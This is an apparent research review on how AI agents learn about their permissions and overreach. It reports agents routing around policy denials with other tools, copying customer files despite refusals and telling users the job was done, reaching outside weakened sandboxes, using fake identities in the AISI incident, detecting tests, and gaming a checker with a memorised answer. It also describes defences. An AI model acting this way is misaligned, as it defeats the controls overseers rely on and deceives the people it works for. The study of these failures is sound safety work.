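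Two of the challenges are especially relevant to memory and permissions. In "read logs", the agent must figure out how its logging works and retrieve its own response to an earlier task from the log files. In "approved directories", it must write to a file that it can't access by default, so it has to understand a custom permission system and then edit the configuration to give itself access.

That scoring makes the results an imperfect measure of what the models knew. An agent that understood the permission system perfectly and asked its user for access would fail "approved directories". Phuong and colleagues meant to measure capability and clearly instructed the models to pursue the goal, so success is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted.

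Phuong and colleagues gave each of seven models 50 attempts at each of eleven challenges, and counted a challenge as passed if the model succeeded in more than 20 per cent of attempts. The models, which are now well behind the best, passed three of the eleven. The researchers would no longer rule out "basic situational awareness" in a model that passed nine.

Later Gemini models have improved unevenly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also gives a score of three out of eleven, but with notable gains on "read logs" and "approved directories". By February 2026, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), that model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but was inconsistent on the others. The three involved the limit on output, the size of the context, and how often a human had to approve the agent's actions.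 In August, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) described that model as stronger still on situational awareness. It could tell when it was in a test environment but could not bypass the restrictions there, and it did not reach the level at which Google DeepMind starts to track the capability.

A low pass rate is less reassuring for an agent with memory than for one without. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of working out a constraint on any one night, which is just short of a pass. Over seven independent nights, it has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and if it stores the answer, it needs to succeed only once. Each attempt at the challenges starts fresh, so they don't measure this effect of memory.

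An outside review published in April 2026 found the suite narrower than its number of challenges suggests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a model that understands its situation could still fail because it lacks persistence or handles tools badly. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that models don't reliably show these specific behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that they lack basic situational awareness.

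The OpenClaw experiment supports the reviewers' point. Its agent identified its operator and reconstructed a research history. This is clearly knowledge about its deployment, but it would not necessarily have helped the agent pass a challenge about editing its own configuration.

### Recognising a test

Other benchmarks measure only whether a model can tell a test from real use. The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 included short texts for models to classify as one or the other, and a later benchmark used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. These older results are mainly of historical interest. *EvalDetectBench*, published in September 2026, tests whether 12 models can distinguish transcripts from 13 current benchmarks from records of real use.

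All 12 had an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge on the earlier benchmark scored 0.83, or 0.95 on agents' transcripts, but the two sets of transcripts differ too much to compare the scores directly.

A score of 0.75 is far from certainty when tests are rare. For example, a judge with that score might flag 68 per cent of tests and 32 per cent of real sessions. If one session in a hundred is a test, only about 2 per cent of flagged sessions will be tests. Memory could make the judgement much more accurate if an agent knew that a run of sessions came from the same environment. Each flag would roughly double the odds that the environment was a test, and six in a row would raise them from 1:99 to almost even, provided each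 session supplied a new clue.

*AwarenessBench* (September 2026) extends the task to three stages, with 1,200 multiple-choice questions on whether a text comes from training, evaluation or deployment. Like *EvalDetectBench*, it tests how well a model classifies text it is given, whereas a working agent must first notice the relevant clue among thousands of lines of unrelated output.

Models can also notice that a setting is artificial and still misunderstand what its builders want. In *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini often treated a contrived environment as a puzzle it was supposed to solve by unconventional means, which sometimes made it more likely to do something undesirable. Similarly, an agent can correctly infer which actions a system blocks and still misjudge which ones its builders meant to forbid.

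### From exploring on request to ordinary work

In both AISI experiments, the agent had instructions to explore its surroundings. An agent with such instructions will open settings files and list everything it can, while one tidying old logs will see only what it comes across during that task. The second agent might find a certificate one month and a username three months later, and never see the list of models.

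But agents sometimes search without being told to. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that, after an escape from a test sandbox in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that training had reinforced some models' habit of searching their environment for hidden files and evaluation code. If training rewards such searches because they help with tasks, agents may search during everyday work too, though most offices have nothing as valuable to find as evaluation code.

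The two experiments also don't isolate knowledge carried over from earlier sessions. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists session histories, daily notes and a file called MEMORY.md among the things OpenClaw stores, but AISI doesn't say in its post whether the agent kept these between rounds. This affects what the repeated hardening shows. If AISI wiped the memory, the agent rediscovered the institute's name from scratch each time. If not, it began the later rounds already knowing the name and only had to find somewhere to confirm it, which is much easier.

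So it remains an inference that an agent doing ordinary work would build up a comparable picture over weeks. The inference is reasonable because the clues in the OpenClaw experiment were mostly of kinds that appear in normal output, and models can evidently interpret them. But it also assumes that the clues stay in memory long enough to be combined, which is doubtful. Summaries tend to keep what an agent needs to continue its task, and that is more likely to include a server's name than the reason for a refusal. An agent might therefore end up with a fairly good map of the layout and a poor map of permissions, but the tests described here did not measure this.

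A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two copies of the maintenance agent the same month of routine jobs, with the same stray names and refusals in the results, and wipe one copy's memory every night. At the end, they would ask both copies which machines hold the backups, who runs the payroll service and which folders the account can open, without letting them look anything up. Testing a third copy that keeps all its records except error messages would show how much the agent learned about the system from failures.

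## Using the map to stay within limits

An agent that starts work without a permission map learns the limits by trying actions that get blocked. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this with Boundary-Bench, a test suite they released that August.

### The cost of meeting limits unprepared

Twelve coding agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, attempted each of 89 command-line tasks three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights and open internet access. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. At the third, it still ran as an ordinary user, but could reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains and write only to its workspace and a few other folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and they encountered them as ordinary errors such as HTTP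 403 and "read-only file system".

Under the strictest policy, the success rates of all twelve were 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower than with no restrictions, and their average cost per task was 16.0 to 167.3 per cent higher. A larger drop in success did not always come with a larger rise in cost. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest cost increase, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost 21.4 per cent more.

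Seven of the tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. About 59 per cent of the additional failures were timeouts and 37 per cent were wrong solutions. Agents almost never stopped early in response to the restrictions.

Under the strictest policy, a third of the trials with complete logs (675 of 2,051) had at least one blocked action. Trials with any network denials averaged 10.5 of them, while those with any privilege denials averaged 1.4. An estimated 62 per cent of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same trial. Some of these were probably automatic, since package installers retry by default. Blocked attempts to write to a read-only folder or use a missing privilege were never repeated, perhaps because those errors look final, whereas a refused connection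 looks like a temporary fault.

Many of the workarounds were permitted. One task needs a statistics package for the language R, and in 31 of 36 trials the main R archive returned a 403 error. The agents tried other sources until they found the package in an approved operating-system repository. This complies with the policy, which restricts where software may come from. The rule about customer data on test-03, however, forbids the result itself.

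Permitted workarounds can still be expensive. Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks many more times with one agent and read all 200 runs under the strictest policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a set of programming tools from source.

One of the impossible tasks was to find the number of tokens in a dataset hosted on a blocked site. In 13 trials, the agent submitted the exact expected number and passed, because the checker tested only for that number. In the trial that the paper describes, the log shows no successful download, so the model may have memorised the answer in training. The agent should have reported that the policy ruled the task out.

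### What remembering might save

Boundary-Bench did not test memory. Each trial began in a fresh sandbox, so any saving from remembered limits is an inference.

A record of denials from an earlier session would probably prevent few of the repeat attempts, because in most of those cases the first denial was presumably still in the agent's context. It could prevent the remaining 38 per cent of network denials, or about four per affected trial, which were first contacts with a blocked destination. Remembering the solution would probably save more, since an agent that found an approved source for the R package last week could go straight to it.

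The extra cost was also predictable, because it was concentrated in 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. On these, success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent and costs rose to about 2.6 times their former level. Success barely changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. Comparing a plan with the policy before any agent runs therefore shows where trouble is likely, and an agent with an accurate permission map could make the same comparison for its own plans.

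Tests in coding agents give mixed evidence that memory helps. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable difference when a small agent was automatically reminded of its latest finding. It solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without. In *REM* (2026), a store of past experience cut token use by 17 per cent and raised the share of tasks solved from 24.9 to 27.6 per cent, although the increase in tasks solved could be due to chance. Both papers tested memory of general experience, not of limits. A direct test would send the same agents back to the same restricted machines, with and without their notes from the first visit.

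### Working from a good map

Suppose that on Thursday afternoon somebody asks the maintenance agent for a storage summary by Friday morning. It must cover 400 usage reports and the size of every archive folder. The agent's records show that the system refused to let its account, svc-maint, list payroll-archive in March because only payroll staff may see what is in it. They also show that the reporting service accepts a steady ten calls a second. The agent could proceed as follows:

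1. **Plan around known limits.** It compares each step of the job with its records before starting. Only payroll-archive is a problem, so it can schedule everything else.
2. **Pace the calls.** At ten calls a second, the 400 reports take 40 seconds and should produce no refusals.
3. **Avoid repeating the denial.** It doesn't try to list payroll-archive again. It also doesn't look for the file sizes in a backup catalogue, because the rule protects information about the folder, whichever tool reads it.
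4. **Recognise what is impossible.** It cannot produce a complete total with its present permissions. It knows this on Thursday afternoon, while the administrator is still at work.
5. **Ask for something specific.** It writes: "I need the total size of payroll-archive for Friday's storage summary. Could you send me the figure, or let svc-maint list the folder until 18:00 today?"

The request in step 5 names the account, the action, the resource, the purpose and the time limit, so the administrator can judge it quickly. It also offers an option that requires no new permission. If the March denial is out of date, the administrator can say so, and the agent doesn't have to test the boundary to find out. If the administrator says no, the agent delivers the summary with one folder marked as missing.

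*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that systems usually enforce privilege when a call runs and give the planner no information about it beforehand. It cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. A permission map could give the planner some of that information, but only about limits the agent has already met. It would not show when a permission is broader than the job requires.

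Because the map may be out of date, the agent should also check its results. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose remembered experience of a tool no longer matched how the tool worked. When the remembered example ended with the agent reading back what it had saved, 88 per cent of runs succeeded, against 58 per cent when the example omitted that step. The agents largely copied whichever procedure they remembered, so stored procedures should include checks.

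### Asking for access

An agent can ask for the right thing only if it knows what is missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested this with a system that checks each tool call against formal rules before running it. Five Qwen models handled simulated customer-service requests. After a denial, the agent received either a message saying only that the call had not run, or one that gave the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

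With the explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered from 48 denials, up from 34, by meeting the missing requirement and retrying the call. That raised the recovery rate from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent of denied actions. Overall task success rose by two points, which could be chance. Agents still did not recover from most denials, partly because some actions broke rules that no approval could override.

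Each confirmation in the system covers one exact action and works once, and the host keeps the record of it. An agent that remembers a customer agreeing to a refund last week therefore cannot use that memory to authorise another refund, and it cannot meet the confirmation requirement by stating that the customer agreed.

Inside a company, a temporary grant of access is the equivalent of a customer's confirmation. AWS recommends granting "just-in-time" access for operations that need higher permissions and revoking it automatically when the operation finishes or the session expires. It suggests credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. In the storage example, an automated workflow could give the agent permission to list the folder and then withdraw it, so the administrator wouldn't have to remember to.

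An agent should not respond to every failure by asking for more privileges. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures, retry at the same privilege level and escalate only as a last resort. This is good advice for faults, but retrying after a clear denial only repeats the refused request, so the agent should move straight to a permitted alternative or ask a question.

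Questions also take up people's time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. An agent can reduce that burden by remembering the answer along with its date and scope, so it doesn't need to ask the same question every night.

### SafeCoEvo's permission lessons

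*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested a system that writes down lessons about authorisation after each task and uses them in later ones. Five parts of the system change with experience: the store of these lessons, a safety prompt, a general memory, a set of procedures and a policy for interpreting the verdicts of a separate guard model.

Each permission lesson is a short text with tags, references to the runs that support it and a mark showing whether feedback has verified it. In one example, before sending, changing or buying anything, the agent should check that the user's original goal authorises the target and the recipient, and that neither came from text it read along the way. Lessons may not name particular tools, destinations or organisations, so the store could not hold the fact that svc-maint may not list payroll-archive. It holds general advice on recognising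 the intended boundary, which a permission map leaves out.

A second model decides what enters the store. After each task, it receives the log and the benchmark's official verdict. It may add a lesson only if the verdict supports it and the lesson would apply to other tasks, and its instructions list making no change as the first option. The model is also told to include exemptions so that a lesson doesn't block harmless work. An automatic check covers only the update's format. The agent sees a permission lesson only if the system retrieves it for the current task, and the lesson is advice that cannot grant new authority.

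Under the instructions for the general memory, a lesson may recommend another method if a call timed out, but if the system withheld an action for safety reasons, the lesson must not recommend getting the same result through another tool. Under this rule, the note that turned a refusal about customer data into "use another tool" should never have entered the memory.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system on a sequence of 1,024 tasks. Unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4 per cent with a fixed version to 18.0 per cent when all five parts could change, and to 14.0 per cent when the researchers also retrained the guard model. Task success rose from 43.8 to 75.2 and then 76.1 per cent. The full version's rate of unsafe outcomes was 10.05 percentage points lower than the best rival system's, and its task success rate was 12.15 points higher.

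These averages conceal a large difference between two kinds of task. The table compares the fixed version with the one that learns lessons, without retraining the guard. All figures are percentages:

| Tasks | Unsafe outcomes, fixed | Unsafe outcomes, with lessons | Task success, fixed | Task success, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sequence, general safety | 33.4 | 29.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
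| Original sequence, deliberate attacks | 25.2 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 79.0 |
| New tasks, general safety | 17.0 | 23.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| New tasks, deliberate attacks | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 86.5 |

Most of the improvement came from resisting attacks without abandoning the user's task. The lessons made results worse on new general safety tasks, but there were only 100 of these, so each difference is six tasks. Retraining the guard on the full sequence brought unsafe outcomes on these tasks back to 17 per cent, no better than the fixed version.

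The general safety rows are probably more relevant to an agent that must follow one company's rules, and the results there are not very encouraging. Cheng and colleagues did not test the permission lessons separately from the other four parts, so their contribution is unknown. The system also learned from an official verdict after every task. A maintenance agent would rarely get one, and without it the second model would have to judge whether an action had been authorised.

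### Policies learned from activity records

The host can use the same records to narrow what the agent can do. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads the log of an account's activity and generates a policy based on the access the account used. AWS suggests reviewing agents' permissions this way every quarter and removing any the agents no longer need.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual tool calls. The system monitors an agent during a trial period and generates a policy for each tool, covering the inputs it accepts, the hours and durations of normal use, and the order in which the agent calls its tools. A policy for one research agent allows it to read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the log. This resembles the cautious planners that treat every condition present at past successes as necessary.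 Under such a policy, a maintenance agent observed only at night could not do the same job by day.

The policies can also be too loose. Abaev and colleagues say the research agent's policy limits it to text files in two folders, but the pattern as printed also matches any text file whose path has no spaces. Patterns learned from ten examples accepted practically any input, and the researchers needed 60 examples to get usefully strict ones.

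In tests on two applications, the system caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly refused 8 of 80 legitimate runs. The samples are small, but at those rates, if one run in a hundred were a violation, about eleven of every twelve refusals would be mistakes. An agent that remembers denials should therefore not record a learned policy's refusal as a decision that somebody made, because it often means only that the request was unusual.

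Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, took a different approach with AgentWarden, which limits the tools that an agent is told about. For a summarising task, it cuts the list from 15 tools to 4 and also blocks the rest. The system was supposed to learn the right list for each type of task from its log, using a reward of the form

reward = task success − 0.3 × (share of offered tools left unused) − 5 × (number of blocked calls)

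In production tests, both trained policies offered a single memory-search tool for every type of task, partly because the formula penalizes unused tools. Offering one tool and using it incurs no such penalty, whereas offering four and using one incurs a penalty of 0.225. The simulated agent in the training tasks also used a fixed fraction of whatever tools it had, so the policy did not properly learn which tools a job required. AgentWarden now detects when a policy offers the same single tool for every type of task and falls back on handwritten rules.

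AgentWarden reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's planted-instruction attacks only slightly, from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent. Hiding tools may also work less well on an agent with memory, since its notes from an earlier session could mention a tool missing from the current list, though the agent would still be blocked from using it.

### When the past was too permissive

The main objection to learning permissions from behaviour is that the policy will also permit access the agent used but didn't need. Suppose the maintenance agent's nightly job opens customers.csv only to check when it was last changed. The folder listing would have shown the date, but the log records a successful read every night, so a policy based on the log would permit the agent to read customer data.

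Abaev and colleagues assume nothing misleading happens during the trial period, and suggest removing rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Removing rare inputs would not catch a read that happens every night, and a reviewer would catch it only by asking what the job is for.

A better approach lets learning remove permissions freely but requires approval to add them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts and updates access rules and a logic solver ensures that any expansion of privileges needs approval. AWS's permission boundaries similarly set a maximum that an agent's role cannot exceed, even if somebody changes its other policies. With such a limit, a policy learned from the log may still include excess permissions the agent already had, but it cannot add more.

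Removing excess access that an agent already uses requires a standard other than its past behaviour. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines sufficient authority for each task and penalises an agent in training only for exceeding it. By that standard, reading customers.csv to find a date would count as excess however often the agent had done it. The difficulty is that somebody has to define what is sufficient for each task.

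That definition also has to cover more than a list of tools. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which every violation uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, and only the arguments, resource or circumstances make the call wrong. They also found that putting the policy in the agent's prompt did not reliably prevent violations, so even a well-informed agent needs a host that checks its calls.

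Widening permissions after each access error can undo the narrowing. AWS warns that developers who do this without investigating accumulate grants that nobody revokes. When a policy is learned from logs, the next review also has a reason to keep any new permission the agent has used, because the log shows it as used. If the agent needs the access only once, a temporary grant is enough. If the log marks the calls made under that grant, the next review can exclude them.

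## How knowledge of the system leads to overreach

An agent can still do what a host's rules are meant to prevent, even if the host checks every call. Most rules cover particular tools or commands, and an agent that remembers weeks of results has a good idea of which unblocked ones would have the same effect.

The maintenance agent could overreach in three ways. It could mistake a denial for a fault, if it reads its note that the move tool fails on test-03 and copies the customer file there with another tool. It could mistake technical access for authorisation, if the disk fills up and it deletes the backups because its account can. Or it could knowingly break a rule, if it remembers that customer data may not go to test servers but copies the file anyway because the job is due by morning.

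These cases can cause the same damage but need different remedies. A clearer error message would help the agent that misread a denial. It would not protect the backups, because the system never issued a denial in that case, and it would not stop the agent that knowingly broke the rule, because that agent had already understood the message.

### Telling the routes apart

A log of tool calls seldom settles which route an agent took. A refused move followed by a successful copy looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the refusal or ignored it. Better evidence comes from changing one thing and running the task again:

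| Route | What the agent believes | What should stop it | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial taken for a fault | The tool is broken and the goal is permitted | A plain reason for the refusal | It does the same after a real fault |
| Access taken for authorisation | Whatever works is permitted | A statement of the rule before it acts | It met no denial and reports the action openly |
| Knowing violation | The rule forbids this | Only a block on the effect itself | It mentions the rule in its reasoning, or hides what it did |

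An omission from an agent's report is weak evidence of bad faith, because agents leave things out for many reasons. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports internal evidence that the model is aware that reckless actions are transgressive. This makes it harder to attribute all of the model's overreach to error, though it doesn't show what the model understood in any particular run.

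When an agent has memory, an investigator also needs the notes that the agent read that night. If the agent read only "The move tool fails on test-03", it didn't know about the rule, even if its log from May contains the full refusal.

### What a recovery hint does to a denial

Developers often add a recovery hint to an error message, suggesting another way to finish the task. Studies including *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) have found that naming another tool improves recovery after a fault. Lian and colleagues tested the effect of the same hint after a denial in *From Denial to Detour*.

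The researchers built 43 scenarios in six domains, including files, payments and cloud administration. In each one, a tool call fails and a second tool could achieve the same effect. The call failed because of a policy refusal, a technical fault or an unexplained error. In the refusal condition, the message explicitly said that the host's policy had denied the call. The researchers also varied what the agent could see afterwards: no second tool, a second tool that nothing pointed to, a hint in another tool's result, or a hint in the failure message itself. Everything else stayed fixed. Nine models attempted each scenario five times under all twelve combinations, giving 23,056 runs after some went missing for one model. A script checked whether the agent then used the second tool to achieve the same effect.

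The main results cover 35 everyday requests. The figures show how often, in per cent, the agent switched to the second tool:

| Model | After a denial, no hint | After a denial, with a hint | After a fault, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 3–30 | 46–100 | 84–99 |
| kimi-k3 | 18 | 17 | 62 |
| deepseek-flash | 6 | 3 | 43 |

Without a hint, all nine models were more likely to switch after a fault than after a denial, by 9 to 50 percentage points, so they could distinguish the two when the message was clear. When a failure had no stated reason, every model switched at a rate within 9 points of its rate after a fault. Summaries tend to omit the reason for a denial, and an agent that reads only that an action "failed" will probably look for another way to do it.

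A one-sentence hint undid most of this restraint in seven of the nine models. The two that resisted it also recovered less often from real faults, so no model combined few bypassed denials with a high recovery rate. The stakes made little difference. With a hint, the models bypassed 62 per cent of high-risk denials, such as a refusal to disable multi-factor authentication, and 48 per cent of low-risk ones. Even when the hint only mentioned a related tool, gpt-6-luna reached the denied effect in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent when it received the full sentence of advice.

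The hint may have made gpt-4o-mini mistake the denial for a fault, since it switched in 100 per cent of runs after a denial and 99 per cent after a fault. Most of the other models that followed the hint still switched less often after a denial, so they had evidently registered the refusal. They often went ahead anyway, perhaps because they read the hint as permission. The experiment shows what changed the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show what they believed.

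Such hints are common in real software. Of the 99 most downloaded Model Context Protocol servers on the package site npm, at least 26 return failure messages with recovery advice. Lian and colleagues collected 403 different denial messages from public policy files for Gemini CLI, and at least 62 included another way to continue. Most of that advice was harmless, such as to edit a template instead of a secrets file. But the message for one rule that blocks a deletion command recommends using the file manager instead.

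### Rules for tools and rules for effects

A rule can cover a tool ("the move tool may not write to test-03") or an effect ("customer data may not reach test-03 by any means"). People usually care about the effect, but rules for tools are much easier to write.

Lian and colleagues tested an agent with and without a hint on real software. They connected OpenAI's agent toolkit to a standard file server and asked the agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. The host blocked the move tool from writing there. Without a hint, gpt-4o-mini stopped in all ten runs and explained that the policy forbade the move. With a hint that suggested the writing tool, it put the file in the folder in nine of ten runs. All nine times it used the copying tool, which neither the hint nor the rule mentioned, so blocking the tool named in the hint would not have stopped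 it. In all nine runs, it told the user that the job was done and didn't mention the refusal.

The other two models took the second route. Of their 20 runs each under the policy, gpt-5.4-nano copied the file straight away in 15 and gpt-6-luna in 6. They received no denial in those runs because the rule covered only moving. In the nine runs where these models received the denial, neither put the file in the folder. They respected refusals fairly well, but often failed to notice that they needed permission when nothing refused them. In another ten runs, gpt-6-luna read a note in the folder about the nightly collection and declined before calling any tool that writes.

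When the host instead blocked every tool that could write to the folder, the file did not get there in any of the 60 runs. The agents still kept trying, and gpt-4o-mini attempted a copy in all ten runs with the hint. After a simulated storage fault, with no policy in force, the models still completed the task in 7 to 10 runs out of 10.

It is hard to know every way of producing an effect. A file server has a handful of tools that write, but an agent with a command line has thousands of ways to copy a file. Of the 468 command-line rules in the Gemini CLI sample, 437 match a command prefix or pattern. One author admitted that an earlier list had let through 94 of the author's own 145 test cases. Checking where the effect happens is more reliable. If test-03 itself refused customer data, the maintenance agent's choice of tool would not matter. But test-03 would have to recognise customer data,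 even after somebody renames or compresses the file.

### Which defences worked

Lian and colleagues then tried several changes to the host on four of the models. A useful defence has to stop the agent after a denial without also stopping it after a fault, so the table gives both rates in per cent, with a hint in the original message:

| Defence | High-risk denials bypassed | Faults recovered from |
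|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 83 |
| Remove hints from all failures | 18 | 34 |
| Remove hints from denials only | 18 | 82 |
| Prompt rule against reaching a denied result another way | 39 | 71 |
| Structured denial that states its scope | 44 | 77 |
| Second model that reviews each call | 7 | 9 |
| Host remembers denied effects | 0 | 81 |
| Remove hints from denials, and remember denied effects | 0 | 82 |

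Removing hints from denials takes little effort and barely reduces recovery, because the host can distinguish a denial from a fault. Without hints, these models still find the other tool 18 per cent of the time. A second model that reviewed each call looked safe only because it blocked nearly everything. Working from the same text as the agent, it stopped 90 per cent of the calls it saw after a denial and 88 per cent of those after a fault.

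The structured denial was disappointing because agents still bypassed 44 per cent of high-risk denials. It named the denied effect, specified that the refusal applied to any tool for the rest of the session, and came with an instruction that suggestions don't grant permission. Clearer labelling is therefore not much of a substitute for removing the bad advice.

The test design guaranteed the zero, because the host recognised denied effects with the same script that scored the scenario and so could not miss one. The experiment instead measured the drawbacks of blocking, which were small. The host's memory never blocked a call after a fault. With the hints removed, it had to intervene in only 15 per cent of denial runs, compared with 61 per cent when they remained.

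All nine models in the study were low-cost, and three ran with reasoning switched off, so the rates may be lower for the best current models. Each run was also a single session, so the results may not apply to an agent that returns a week later with notes.

### Risky substitutes after ordinary faults

An agent can also overreach when it correctly concludes that a tool has broken. *Recovery Gone Too Far*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), examines agents that call a substitute tool after an ordinary fault such as a rate limit. Whether the substitute is acceptable depends on the state of what it acts on. A forced update to a code repository, for example, may erase other people's work. According to Lian and colleagues, agents crossed the boundary of the task in 23 to 97 per cent of the study's risky scenarios. The agent in these cases has no denial to misread, but it assumes that any working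 way of reaching a permitted goal is also permitted.

Sometimes the tool that fails is the one that makes the next step safe, and the agent continues anyway. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it. When the researchers made the protective step fail, agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the fault hit at random. The agent completed the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so anyone who checked only the result would have been satisfied.

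Some of this overreach comes closer to a knowing violation. In a follow-up, Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected operations after receiving genuine confirmation that the protection was missing. In two thirds of a separate set of 864 runs, a system checked the required conditions immediately before each sensitive effect. It prevented every loss of protection in those runs, while the remaining third had 97 losses. The system also rejected all 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority, the mistake an agent would make by acting on a remembered approval.

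The way researchers score recovery may be partly to blame. Bench2Robust, a 2026 benchmark by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, includes access errors among its failures. Lian and colleagues point out that if the original path stays blocked, the benchmark counts switching to an equivalent tool as correct. Switching is the right response to an expired login, but not when a policy forbids access. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a supervising agent whose instructions after a permission denial are not to retry but to "use an alternative source or honestly report unavailability". Reporting unavailability is good advice, but the instruction to use an alternative source could send the maintenance agent to the backup catalogue for the payroll file sizes. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), an agent that noted that a tool was "denied" and quickly moved on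 to something else scored 9.4 for the task.

These benchmarks simulate broken tools, so their scores are fair for what they test. But developers who train on them could end up rewarding agents for treating every refusal as an obstacle. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also scores side effects, and finds that many models treat a limited change as permission to alter linked records or notify more people. For instance, an agent asked to answer a customer's email might also comment on the internal incident ticket. This is an ordinary case of mistaking access for authorisation, and a benchmark that measures only whether the customer got an answer would not detect it.

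### Reaching outside a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on agents that exceed their limits unprompted. In November 2026, the company reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

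Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's test for this. Each scenario gives the model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. The test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The tasks may add urgency or ask the model to search, but they never tell or authorise it to leave the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

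Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. Mythos 5 used what was there without reasonable justification in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. But the newest models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

One of Anthropic's mitigations was a prompt that described the sandbox, stated the limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. It cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent, and to about 2 per cent or less for the newest models. An agent that had already decided to break the rules would not change much on hearing them again, so a drop that large suggests that most attempts came from models that mistook access for permission. Attempts that continue despite a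 clear statement of the rules are more likely to be deliberate. Yang reports that with every mitigation combined, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic cautions that these rates are not probabilities for real use, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts comparable behaviour, including cases with checks disabled, at fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and says the behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task, not an independent goal. The low rates for the newest models may also make them look better behaved than they are. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that awareness of a possible test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Those transcripts come from a different evaluation,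 and nobody has published how the awareness changed the choices.

### The AISI incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had been testing models on a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project using fake identities. AISI believes no real harm resulted.

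AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block malicious activity, so the incident was not a sandbox escape. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, and the tasks were close to impossible. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own model took "unsanctioned" actions, meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the test, in 9 of 43 runs.

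An agent that uses fake identities may think it is playing a game against invented people, with deception as a move in the game, so the fake identities don't prove that it knowingly broke the rules. AISI said its analysis gave a mixed picture, and it was right to acknowledge that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. Much of the behaviour could also have come from the agent mistaking access for authorisation, since the system permitted the access and no rule prohibited it.

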